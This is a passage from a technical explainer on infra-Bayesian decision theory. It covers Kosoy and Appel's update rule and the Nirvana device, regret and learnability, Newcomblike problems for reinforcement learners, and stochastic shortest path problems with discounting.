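Here $L$ is 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the utility function, and $\mu(\cdot)$ is an expectation under $\mu$. In the example, A ends up with a total weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.3, and B with a total weight of 0.01 and a constant of 0.594. An update usually gives the members of an ordinary credal set different total weights and constants, so the result is no longer an ordinary credal set.

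Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, before infra-Bayesianism, representing beliefs as rankings of actions. Kosoy and Appel later combined the rule with reinforcement learning.

### A scale factor in place of a probability

A Bayesian agent finishes an update by dividing by the probability of the observation. In the example, that probability could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5, so there is no single number to divide by. Kosoy and Appel instead rescale the values so that the worst possible continuation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

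If every history after the observation had utility 0, the agent's guarantee would be 0.3, the lower of the two constants. If every such history had utility 1, A would be worth 0.8 and B 0.604, so the guarantee would be 0.604. Subtracting 0.3 from each value and dividing by 0.304, the difference between the two guarantees, gives updated values of about 0.97 for X and about 0.33 for Y.

With A alone, the gap would be 0.5, and with B alone it would be 0.01. So for a single environment, the scale factor is the ordinary probability of the observation, but for a set it also depends on what the agent would have received without that observation. If the agent would have received 0 instead of 0.6, the factor would be 0.01, and if it would have received 1, the factor would be 0.5. Kosoy and Appel warn that these factors don't add up as probabilities do.

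For a belief function $\Theta$, the factor also depends on the agent's policy. Let $h$ be the observed history and $\pi_{\neg h}$ a partial policy that specifies everything the agent does except after $h$. Write $f\star_h g$ for the utility function that equals $f$ on histories beginning with $h$ and $g$ on all others. The factor is then

$$P=\max_{\pi>\pi_{\neg h}}V_\Theta(\pi,\,1\star_h g)\;-\;V_\Theta(\pi_{\neg h},\,0\star_h g)$$

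where the maximum covers every full policy that extends $\pi_{\neg h}$.

### Nirvana on a history that did not happen

Suppose an agent's policy is to pay in counterfactual mugging, and it sees the coin land tails. In the environment where Omega predicted a refusal, the agent would have reached Nirvana after heads. The update would have to store the value of the excluded heads branch, which is ½ × ∞, so the constant $b$ would be infinite.

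Kosoy and Appel avoid this by first discarding every a-measure that gives Nirvana a positive probability on any history that doesn't begin with $h$. After tails, only the environment where Omega predicted payment remains, so the agent expects its million. Discarding the others can't change the agent's choice, because their value was already infinite whatever the agent did next, so Murphy would never have used them.

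If the coin lands heads, the agent keeps both environments, because neither leads to Nirvana after tails. Nirvana can occur on the observed history, where it still stops Murphy from choosing a false prediction. With the finite version of Nirvana, the constant could store the reward, and the agent would not need to discard anything.

The full update for a continuation $\pi'$ has five steps:

1. Combine $\pi'$ with $\pi_{\neg h}$ into one policy and take the set that $\Theta$ assigns to it.
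2. Discard every a-measure with a positive probability of Nirvana off the observed history.
3. In each remaining measure $m$, keep only the histories that begin with $h$, and delete $h$ from the front of each.
4. Add the expected utility of the excluded histories to the constant.
5. Subtract the worst-case value, divide by $P$, and add any missing boundary points.

In symbols, each a-measure that survives step 2 changes as follows:

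$$(m,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\frac{1}{P}\Big(m|_h,\;\; b+m(0\star_h g)-V_\Theta(\pi_{\neg h},\,0\star_h g)\Big)$$

If $P$ is above zero, updating a hypothesis gives another hypothesis of the same type (causal, pseudocausal or acausal). Updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both together.

### Why the agent keeps to its plan

The value of a whole policy before the update has a simple relation to the value of its continuation afterwards:

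$$V_\Theta(\pi_{\neg h}\bullet\pi',\;f\star_h g)\;=\;V_\Theta(\pi_{\neg h},\,0\star_h g)\;+\;P\cdot V_{\Theta|h}(\pi',\,f_h)$$

Here $\pi_{\neg h}\bullet\pi'$ is the combined policy, $\Theta|h$ is the updated hypothesis, and $f_h$ is $f$ applied to what follows $h$. In the first example, X has value 0.3 + 0.304 × 0.967 = 0.594, the same as in the original plan.

The first term on the right and the factor $P$ are the same for every continuation, so a continuation with a higher updated value also had a higher value at the start. The updated agent ranks its options as the original agent would have ranked them for that situation. This is *dynamic consistency*, Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5. If $P$ is zero, the agent can't rescale, but it also had no preference to preserve, because its guarantee was the same for every continuation.

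Dynamic consistency requires the agent to remember what it would have done in histories that did not occur. Kosoy and Appel illustrate updating with a fair coin, which lands heads in their example. The agent sees the coin before saying "heads" or "tails". In an environment called Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another, called Reverse Heads, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

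| What the agent would have said after tails | Constant in Copy | Constant in Reverse Heads | Saying "heads" now guarantees | Saying "tails" now guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| "Heads" | 0 | 0.25 | **0.25** | 0 |

The agent has seen the same thing in both rows, but the better answer is different. A Bayesian agent could ignore the other branch, because its value adds the same amount to the average for both options. Under maximin, that branch matters because it determines which environment is worst.

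Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that real agents don't fully know what their policy would do in histories that never happened, and they treat knowing this as a theoretical ideal. Kosoy suspects that a simpler rule, which discards everything except the current state, would do almost as well in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other.

One reader questioned the ideal itself, asking why an agent that has seen the coin land heads should defer to an earlier self that still cared about tails. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to an earlier prior. The guarantees for a learning algorithm are defined from its starting point, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that starting point. Kosoy allowed for exceptions where the later self reasons better, for example after running a computation whose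 result the earlier self did not know. This argument supports deferring to the earlier self as a way to meet the guarantees, but it won't persuade someone who rejects those guarantees.

### Combining hypotheses into a prior

To learn, the agent needs a prior over several hypotheses. Mixing these hypotheses for a given policy means taking every possible combination of one a-measure from each hypothesis and averaging the a-measures in each combination by prior weight. Some of these combinations cause problems when Nirvana is present.

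For example, suppose Omega predicts which of two buttons the agent will press at step 2 and gives it a reward at step 1. Under a "pro-left" hypothesis, Omega gives 1 if it predicts left and 0 if it predicts right. Under a "pro-right" hypothesis, the rewards are reversed. Under both hypotheses, a false prediction leads to Nirvana. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight of ½.

Murphy may now combine the "predicts right" environment from the pro-left hypothesis with the "predicts left" environment from the pro-right hypothesis. Both give 0 at step 1. At step 2, the agent has a 50% chance of Nirvana whichever button it presses. If only the reward at step 1 counts, a plan that stops there is worth 0, because it ends before Nirvana can occur, while every full policy is worth 0.5, because Murphy has to avoid the combination. The combination makes a chance of Nirvana unavoidable when Nirvana hasn't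 already happened, which the extreme-point condition forbids. Each hypothesis satisfies that condition by itself, since the agent can always avoid Nirvana by pressing the predicted button.

Kosoy and Appel solve the problem by removing Nirvana from the hypotheses, mixing what remains, and then putting Nirvana back. Without Nirvana, pressing left earns 1 under the pro-left hypothesis and 0 under the pro-right one, so it is worth 0.5 under the mixture, as is pressing right. The theorist then derives the sets for short plans from the sets for full policies, so a plan that stops at step 1 is also worth 0.5.

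To restore Nirvana, the theorist extends the a-measures for each short plan to longer plans, with the rule that the agent reaches Nirvana as soon as it acts beyond the end of the short plan. The mixture then corresponds to a set of ordinary environments again. The added a-measures don't lower the value of any policy, because Murphy avoids them. The procedure works for causal hypotheses because removing Nirvana from them always leaves pseudocausal hypotheses, and mixtures of those are pseudocausal after rescaling.

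When the agent updates a mixture of Nirvana-free hypotheses, it multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by that hypothesis's scale factor $P$, much as Bayes' rule multiplies by a likelihood. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the set containing A and B from the first example and to a single environment where the observation has probability 0.1. The factors are 0.304 and 0.1, so the weights become about 0.75 and 0.25. If missing the observation were worth 0 in A and B, the factor for their set would be 0.01 and its new weight about 0.09.

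The new weights therefore reflect both the evidence and how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens after the observation. A hypothesis has a factor of zero and drops out if it implies that nothing the agent does can matter any more.

### Regret and learnability

*Regret* measures how much an agent loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. For policy $\pi$ and hypothesis $\Theta$, it is

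$$R(\pi,\Theta,U_\gamma)=\max_{\pi^*}V_\Theta(\pi^*,U_\gamma)-V_\Theta(\pi,U_\gamma)$$

where $U_\gamma$ is the discounted utility. In the first example, a plan to take Y has a regret of 0.594 − 0.4 = 0.194. The conditions on hypotheses keep regret finite even when Nirvana's reward is infinite.

A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if the agent can choose a policy for each discount factor $\gamma$ so that its regret approaches zero under every hypothesis in the collection as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A patient agent has time to find out which hypothesis holds. For example, if it has a few levers that it can pull as often as it likes, it can mostly pull the one that has done best so far and test the others less and less often.

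Exploration doesn't help if a mistake is permanent. Suppose one of two doors leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which. Whichever door it tries first, its regret is 1 under one of the hypotheses, no matter how patient it is. Learning theorists call a permanent mistake like this a *trap*, and death is the most obvious real example.

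If a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent that maximises value under a prior over the collection will learn it, provided every hypothesis has positive weight (Proposition 12). Because the collection is learnable, some family of policies drives the regret under every hypothesis to zero, and therefore also the average regret under the prior. The agent's policy has the lowest possible average regret, so its average also goes to zero. The regret under any single hypothesis is at most the average divided by that hypothesis's weight. If the average is 0.0005 and a hypothesis has weight 0.01, its regret is at most 0.05.

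The proposition doesn't establish which collections are learnable, which Appel described as a big unstudied problem. Kosoy later proved learnability for a broad class in which the world has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Nirvana can't be one of those states, because nothing follows it.

Hypotheses can still be learnable when Nirvana's reward is infinite, because values and regret then depend only on the Nirvana-free a-measures. A collection of hypotheses is therefore learnable with Nirvana exactly when it is learnable after Nirvana is removed. It remains to be shown whether an agent can learn the policy-dependent problems that Nirvana represents, and whether those problems contain traps.

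### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on regret leaves out Nirvana, so it doesn't answer this question. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies hypotheses that assign a credal set of observations to each action, with rewards between 0 and 1. Several hypotheses may be true of the same environment. An algorithm with low regret under all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If one true hypothesis guarantees 0.3 per step and another 0.6, the agent can expect at least roughly 0.6.

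*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* examines how much computation such learning takes. Its agent has to learn the credal set, but only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. The paper notes that this is easier than the goal in smoothed online learning, a related field, where the agent has to match the best hypothesis in hindsight.

The easier target also has a drawback, which one critic of the theory illustrated with a hot stove. Suppose an agent has learned that the stove always burns it, and its true hypothesis guarantees 0.6. If the rest of the world turns out better than the worst case and would bring the agent 0.9, the agent could burn its hand often enough to lose 0.3 and still have no regret. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound allows this, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied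 a benefit. Kosoy also suggested that occasional touching may be unavoidable, because an agent with a rich enough prior can never be certain that touching the stove has no useful effect elsewhere.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores only the corner points of each set of a-measures, which is enough because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. With a single a-measure, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four test environments. For Newcomb's problem, they let the set of a-measures depend directly on the policy instead of using Nirvana, so the agent can randomise. It chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy they tested, but it was given the payoffs and the accuracy beforehand, so it had nothing to learn.

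The test of learning uses two levers that pay out with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, pulling the better lever also sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever pays out more often but assigns no probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median total regret was 9.6, against about 610 for a Bayesian agent that assigned a 1% probability to the world being risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse lever loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to choosing it 99 times.

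Aryal and colleagues report that their regret bounds are still linear, meaning the bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Such a bound doesn't show that average regret per step approaches zero, as learnability requires. So far, their agent also handles only problems without changing states, where the consequences of a decision don't carry over from one step to the next.

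## Is Nirvana needed at all?

Nirvana is an outcome that never happens, with a reward high enough to make the agent choose correctly. Critics could therefore call it an arbitrary device. Kosoy and Appel's own theorems show that a theorist can do without it, although doing so has a drawback.

### Taking Nirvana out and putting it back

Theorem 3.1 in their 2020 account links pseudocausal hypotheses to causal ones with Nirvana, as mentioned earlier. It also guarantees that adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis, then deleting every a-measure that gives Nirvana positive weight, returns exactly the original hypothesis. Theorem 3.2 establishes the same for acausal hypotheses, with surmeasures in place of ordinary measures.

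To add Nirvana, the theorist uses the same rule as when restoring it to a prior. For every shorter version of the full plan, each history $h$ at which the shorter version stops becomes

$$I(h)=\begin{cases} h & \text{if the full plan also stops at } h\\ h\,a\,N & \text{if the full plan continues with action } a\end{cases}$$

Counterfactual mugging can be used to test this with a small decision tree. At step 1, the agent waits while the coin lands. At step 2, it pays or refuses if the coin shows heads. If the coin shows tails, it waits again and receives either the million or nothing. Without Nirvana, the hypothesis has one distribution for each policy. An agent that pays gets "heads, pays" or "tails, million", each half the time. An agent that refuses gets "heads, refuses" or "tails, nothing". The table shows what the formula adds for the agent that pays.

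| What the shorter plan covers | After heads, the agent pays and | After tails, the agent waits and |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches | loses $100 | receives the million |
| Only the tails branch | reaches Nirvana | receives the million or nothing |
| Only the heads branch | loses $100 | reaches Nirvana |
| Only the coin toss | reaches Nirvana | reaches Nirvana |
| Nothing | reaches Nirvana before the toss | reaches Nirvana before the toss |

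The second row allows either result after tails because a plan that covers only that branch doesn't specify whether the agent would pay after heads. When the result is "nothing", this row is the environment in which Omega wrongly predicted a refusal. The formula contains nothing about Omega or predictions, but it produces the same false-prediction environment that was written by hand in the original construction. Only the first row has a finite value, so Murphy picks it, and paying is worth $499,950 as before.

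Without Nirvana, the theorist can no longer read the agent's beliefs as a set of environments. No ordinary environment can produce both of the original distributions, because its response to tails can't depend on what the agent would have done after heads. With Nirvana, each environment has to match only one of the two policies, because an agent that follows the other policy may end up in Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel prove that every causal hypothesis corresponds to a set of environments in this way (Proposition 1), provided the environments can have their own scales and constants.

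They leave the choice to philosophical taste, but the options also differ in practice. An environment takes one action at a time, the format most reinforcement-learning methods use, while a belief function takes the agent's policy as input. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* keeps the step-by-step format without an extra observation by using *semi-environments*, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1.

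### Where the maximal reward comes from

The translation theorems don't explain why Nirvana's reward has to be so high. Appel explained this in 2021, starting from hypotheses that don't take the agent's actions as input.

A *third-person* hypothesis describes the agent as part of the world, so it covers both what the agent does and what it sees. A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as input and describes only what follows. Reinforcement learning environments are first-person.

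For Newcomb's problem, a third-person hypothesis can consist of two complete histories, "takes one box, gets $1,000,000" and "takes both boxes, gets $1,000". The hypothesis assigns them no weights, so it leaves open what the agent will do. It includes no history in which Omega predicts wrongly, because Omega never does.

To choose an action, the agent needs a first-person version. The obvious way to get one is to condition on the action, by assuming that the agent takes one box and ruling out the history where it takes both. But updating an a-measure requires storing some value for the histories it rules out. After an ordinary observation, that value is the utility those histories would have had. Appel argues that this is the wrong value to store after the agent's own decision, because the agent no longer cares what would have happened if it had decided otherwise. The simplest replacements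 are 0 and 1.

Suppose one distribution gives an action probability 0.2, another gives it probability 0.8, and the action leads to a utility of 0.5 under both.

| Value stored for the excluded histories | Distribution with 0.2 | Distribution with 0.8 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

With 0, the minimum comes from the distribution that gives the action a low probability, while with 1 it comes from the one that gives it a high probability. The latter distribution is the better guide to what happens if the agent takes the action. If a third distribution made the action certain, the minimum in the second row would be the correct 0.5, while the first row's would still be 0.1.

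Now the agent can convert its hypothesis about Newcomb's problem, with $1,000,000 counting as 1. If it takes one box, the first history is worth 1 and the excluded second history also counts as 1, so the lowest value is 1. If it takes both, the excluded first history counts as 1 and the second is worth 0.001, so the lowest value is 0.001. The agent therefore takes one box. These values match the original Nirvana table, with 1 in place of infinity, even though the theorist never wrote a rule about false predictions.

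The same conversion works one step at a time. Each complete history then acts as a script. If the agent's action matches the script, the agent receives the script's next observation. If it doesn't match, the script has no next observation, and the result is a contradiction (an empty set of possibilities). Appel proves that replacing the contradiction with Nirvana, an absorbing state worth 1, leaves the value of every policy unchanged (Theorem 7).

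Taking minimums fixes the value of an empty set, so this doesn't just move the arbitrary choice there. Combining an empty set with any other set adds no members, so it can't lower the other set's minimum. The minimum over the empty set must therefore be at least as high as every other minimum, which puts it at the top of the scale.

Appel also found similar behaviour in *modal decision theory*, where an agent searches for proofs about what its actions would lead to. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, then assuming that it does take it leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including a maximal payoff, so the agent takes the action. Appel considers modal decision theory a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework.

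This argument is a good defence of Nirvana for anyone who already accepts worst-case choice, but it doesn't justify worst-case choice itself. It also has an awkward consequence when a hypothesis makes overly certain predictions about the agent.

### Hypotheses that predict the agent's own action

The *cosmic ray problem* is a standard objection to evidential decision theory. An agent gets 0.4 for going left and 0.5 for going right, but a cosmic ray might flip its decision and corrupt its later choices, in which case it gets 0. If the agent is almost sure that it will go left, then going right would be strong evidence that a cosmic ray had struck. An evidential agent therefore goes left, which confirms its expectation.

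Appel applied the conversion to three versions of this problem, with excluded histories counting as 1.

| Third-person hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left without a ray (0.999), right with a ray (0.001) | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Two distributions: certainly left without a ray, or certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| Two distributions: left without a ray (0.999) and right with a ray (0.001), or right without a ray (0.999) and left with a ray (0.001) | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

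In the first row, the agent goes right for a bad reason. All of the 0.999 comes from histories in which it goes left, which count as 1 once it decides to go right. It would make the same choice if going right led off a cliff. Appel worried about an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it is confident that it won't.

Appel's remedy is to leave the agent's action open by including in the set, for each action, at least one distribution that makes that action likely. The other two rows do this. In the second, going right causes the cosmic ray, so the agent should avoid going right. In the third, rays are rare whichever way the agent intends to go, so it should take the better path. Hypotheses like these give the agent no incentive to prove them wrong, because Murphy can choose a distribution in which the agent was expected to act as it did.

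A prior also limits the damage if Nirvana's reward is finite. Suppose Nirvana is worth 1, and a hypothesis with 10% of the weight implies that the agent never takes a certain action, while under the remaining 90% the agent can take it and gets 0. The action is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the agent will usually have a better option. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, the same 10% makes the action infinitely valuable. This counts in favour of the finite version, although that version misrepresents predictions that the agent is unlikely to test.

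Appel's finite results assume that any history that reaches Nirvana has a total value of 1. Appel left open how to extend them to the version that gives reward 1 at each step after Nirvana is reached. That version has the problem with distant predictions described earlier.

### What happens to a learner without any substitute

A theorist who omits Nirvana still has to connect Omega's prediction to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies standard learners that have no such connection. These *value-based* learners estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. But the environment responds to the policy as well as the action, so each estimate is valid only for the policy the agent was following at the time.

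The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving looks better. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers cut them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

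In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box may contain 10 and the other box always holds 5. Omega knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, but doesn't foresee the particular choice, and it fills the closed box with probability $p$. The average rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p+5$$

Taking both boxes looks better by 5 whatever $p$ is, so the learner shifts towards it. As it does, $p$ falls to zero, and the agent ends up with 5 per round instead of the 10 it would have earned by always taking one box.

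Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it uses is the best available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always chooses the action with the highest estimate, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box, but only because it never learns that taking both would pay more.

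Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy. A learner that always gives most of its probability to one city can't reach it, so it keeps switching between cities. Learners that shift their probabilities gradually can do better. In a variant where survival is worth 10 and dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Simulated learners found it reliably if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where even these learners never converge, although a ratifiable policy exists.

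The failure in Newcomb's problem comes from counting the 15 that the agent gets by taking both boxes when Omega expected it to take one. Nirvana would keep that payoff out of a maximin agent's calculation. But Omega knows only the agent's probabilities, so an agent that randomises sometimes does take both boxes and find the closed one full. The theorist would therefore have to treat the probabilities as the agent's action, as in the earlier example with an external random-number generator, and send the agent to Nirvana only when Omega got the probabilities wrong.

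Bell and colleagues also mention learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions. This avoids the problem in principle, but they weren't sure how practical it would be.

### A working agent that evaluates whole policies

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built also evaluates whole policies. It keeps a list of candidate policies, each of which specifies a probability for every action. At each step it does the following:

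1. For each candidate, find the lowest value over a set of a-measures, which may differ from one candidate to another.
2. Select the candidate with the highest result and draw an action from it.
3. Pass both the policy and the action to the environment.
4. Update the a-measures on the observation.

Steps 1 and 3 already take the policy into account, so this agent doesn't need Nirvana.

For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the visible box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor expects it to do so with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The agent's average reward is

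$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p)$$

Raising $p$ increases the average payoff when $10(2\alpha-1)$ is greater than 1, or when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, always taking one box averages $9 and always taking both averages $2. The simulated agent switched from two boxes to one at the threshold, as it should. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in both versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, also from Bell and colleagues' paper.

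Worst-case reasoning contributes nothing to the result on Newcomb's problem. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so each policy has a single expected value and Murphy has nothing to choose. An agent that only compared the expected rewards of whole policies would have done as well. The paper says that its agent takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an evidential agent. But it also notes that an evidential agent would take one box here, so this test can't distinguish the two agents' reasons.

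The minimum does affect the choice in a test with two levers whose payout probabilities may change at every step in an unknown way. The first lever's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. This choice loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better lever, when the first lever is at its best and the second at its worst. Always pulling the first could lose 0.5, in the opposite case. The Bayesian agents used for comparison are each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some pull the first lever. This is a weak baseline, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second lever.

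The experiments on levers with a hidden risk of losing 1,000 used stronger baselines. Besides the Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, they included one that uses *Thompson sampling*. This agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true. In mostly risky worlds, the catastrophe rate was 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent and about 65% for both kinds of Bayesian agent when their prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1%. With that prior, Thompson sampling's extra exploration barely helped, and its median regret was 595. With the correct prior, its median regret was 28.8, three times that of the infra-Bayesian agent.

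All of these problems have finitely many outcomes and no changing states, and listing candidate policies would be hard to extend beyond them. Suppose the list includes 11 possible probabilities for choosing between two actions. A one-step problem then has 11 candidates. A two-step problem with two possible observations has 11⁵, or about 160,000, because the agent must choose after each of five histories (the empty one and four action-observation pairs). An environment with Nirvana needs only the history and the next action, which is the form that step-by-step planning methods use, but Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems to future work.

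## What is an ordinary ending worth to an agent?

Nirvana is given the highest possible reward so that Murphy, who minimises the agent's reward, avoids it. An ordinary ending, such as a death or a finished game, has no such natural value. The agent can actually reach it, so its value has to be compared with the value of continuing. This comparison doesn't require Murphy, and most of the work on it concerns agents that maximise expected reward.

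### When a total is finite

With discounting, the value is finite because $U$ is a weighted average of bounded rewards. An undiscounted sum can be infinite, or it can fail to settle. For example, rewards that alternate between 1 and −1 give running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

Undiscounted sums of rewards stay finite if the agent is sure to finish. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give the standard treatment in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, using costs instead of rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action, incurs a cost and moves at random to another state, until it reaches a destination where it stays at no further cost. They call a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state.

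With finitely many states, a proper policy has a finite expected cost. Suppose there are 10 states and the policy has at least a 25% chance of reaching the destination within 10 steps, wherever it starts. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 steps is then at most 0.75², after 30 steps at most 0.75³, and so on. The expected number of steps is at most 10/0.25 = 40, and if no step costs more than 3, the expected total cost is at most 120.

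With infinitely many states, a process can be certain to end and still have an infinite expected length. For example, it might last 2 steps with probability ½, 4 steps with probability ¼, 8 steps with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected length, so the total is infinite. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) calls a policy proper in this setting only if its expected number of steps is finite.

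The agent also has to be able to find the best policy. The usual method is to solve *Bellman's equation*, which sets the cost of each state equal to the immediate cost of the best action plus the expected cost of the state that follows. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the equation has exactly one solution, and that some proper policy is optimal, under two main assumptions: at least one policy is proper, and every improper policy has infinite cost from some starting state. (They also need a technical condition on the available actions, which holds if there are finitely many.)

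In one example, the agent can leave at a cost of 2, or stay at a cost of 1 and choose again. If $x$ is the cost of the best policy, Bellman's equation is $x=\min(2,\,1+x)$, and the only solution is 2. Staying forever has infinite cost, so the agent leaves.

In another example, the agent can leave and earn 1, which counts as a cost of −1, or move back and forth between two states at no cost. The equation becomes $x=\min(-1,\,x)$. The correct answer is −1, but every number below −1 also satisfies the equation. If an agent starts with the mistaken belief that it can earn 100 later, applying the equation won't correct that belief. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) avoids the problem by requiring every step to cost at least some fixed positive amount. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013)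 shows that if cycles can have zero or negative cost, the optimal costs may not satisfy Bellman's equation, and an improper policy may be optimal.

These assumptions suit an agent that receives a negative reward at each step. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step instead, any policy with some chance of never finishing has infinite expected total reward. A 1% chance of going on forever is then as good as certainty. Infinite reward for Nirvana creates the same problem for an agent that maximizes expected reward.

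### Discounting as a chance of ending

One can read the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving each step. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) describes the standard conversion, which multiplies the probability of every move by $\gamma$ and assigns the remaining $1-\gamma$ to a move into a zero-cost terminal state. Every policy is then proper, because each step has the same chance of ending the process.

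To see why the values match, let $T$ be the number of steps the agent completes before the ending. It completes the first step for certain and each later one with probability $\gamma$, so it reaches step $n$ with probability $\gamma^n$. For any sequence of rewards, the expected *undiscounted* total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{T-1} r_n\Big]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\Pr(T>n)\,r_n=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n=\frac{U}{1-\gamma}$$

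Dividing by $1-\gamma$ scales every policy's value by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The agent from the beginning, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 on each of its first three steps, would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 on average. Multiplying this by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives the 0.271 calculated earlier. The agent's expected lifetime is $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it would be 100 steps.

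The equivalence holds only for an ending that is worth 0, that is equally likely at every step and that the agent can't influence. A designer who chooses $\gamma=0.99$ also doesn't necessarily expect the agent to break down after 100 steps. As Hansen notes, discounting is popular partly because it guarantees that the standard algorithms converge.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose reaching a goal incurs a single immediate penalty of 12, while circling incurs a penalty of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total penalty for circling forever is infinite, so the agent goes to the goal. With $\gamma=0.9$, that total is only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent circles forever. On the survival reading, the agent keeps circling because it expects the episode to end after 10 steps on average, with no further penalty.

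A designer might want to combine two discount factors, one for short-term and one for long-term concerns. *Death and discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) shows that such a combination in general describes a process in which the agent lacks some information, rather than one with several time scales. For example, suppose the weight on step $n$ is the average of $0.5^n$ and $0.9^n$. An agent would use these weights if a hidden coin toss had permanently fixed its chance of surviving each step at either 0.5 or 0.9. At the start, its chance of surviving the first step is 0.7. If it has survived ten steps, the fixed chance is very probably 0.9, so its chance of surviving the next step is about 0.9.

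### Endings and time limits

In reinforcement learning, experimenters typically stop a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps and restart it elsewhere, so that it sees more varied situations. Many recorded endings are therefore neither deaths nor finished tasks. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that learners often treat such a time limit as if the environment itself had ended the run.

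The mistake enters through the way a learner estimates values. After each step, a common method adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards a target $y$, which combines the reward $r$ just received with the current estimate $\hat v(s')$ for the state $s'$ that followed. Pardo and colleagues give the correct target for a task that would have continued without the time limit:

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment itself ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

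Suppose a robot earns 1 per step by walking and could go on forever, with $\gamma=0.99$. If the discounted sum isn't multiplied by $1-\gamma$, walking is worth 100. When a time limit cuts the episode off, the correct target for the last step is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a learner that records the cutoff as a true ending uses a target of 1. The robot walks just as well at the cutoff as in the middle of an episode, so the learner receives contradictory targets for the same state and settles on an inaccurate average.

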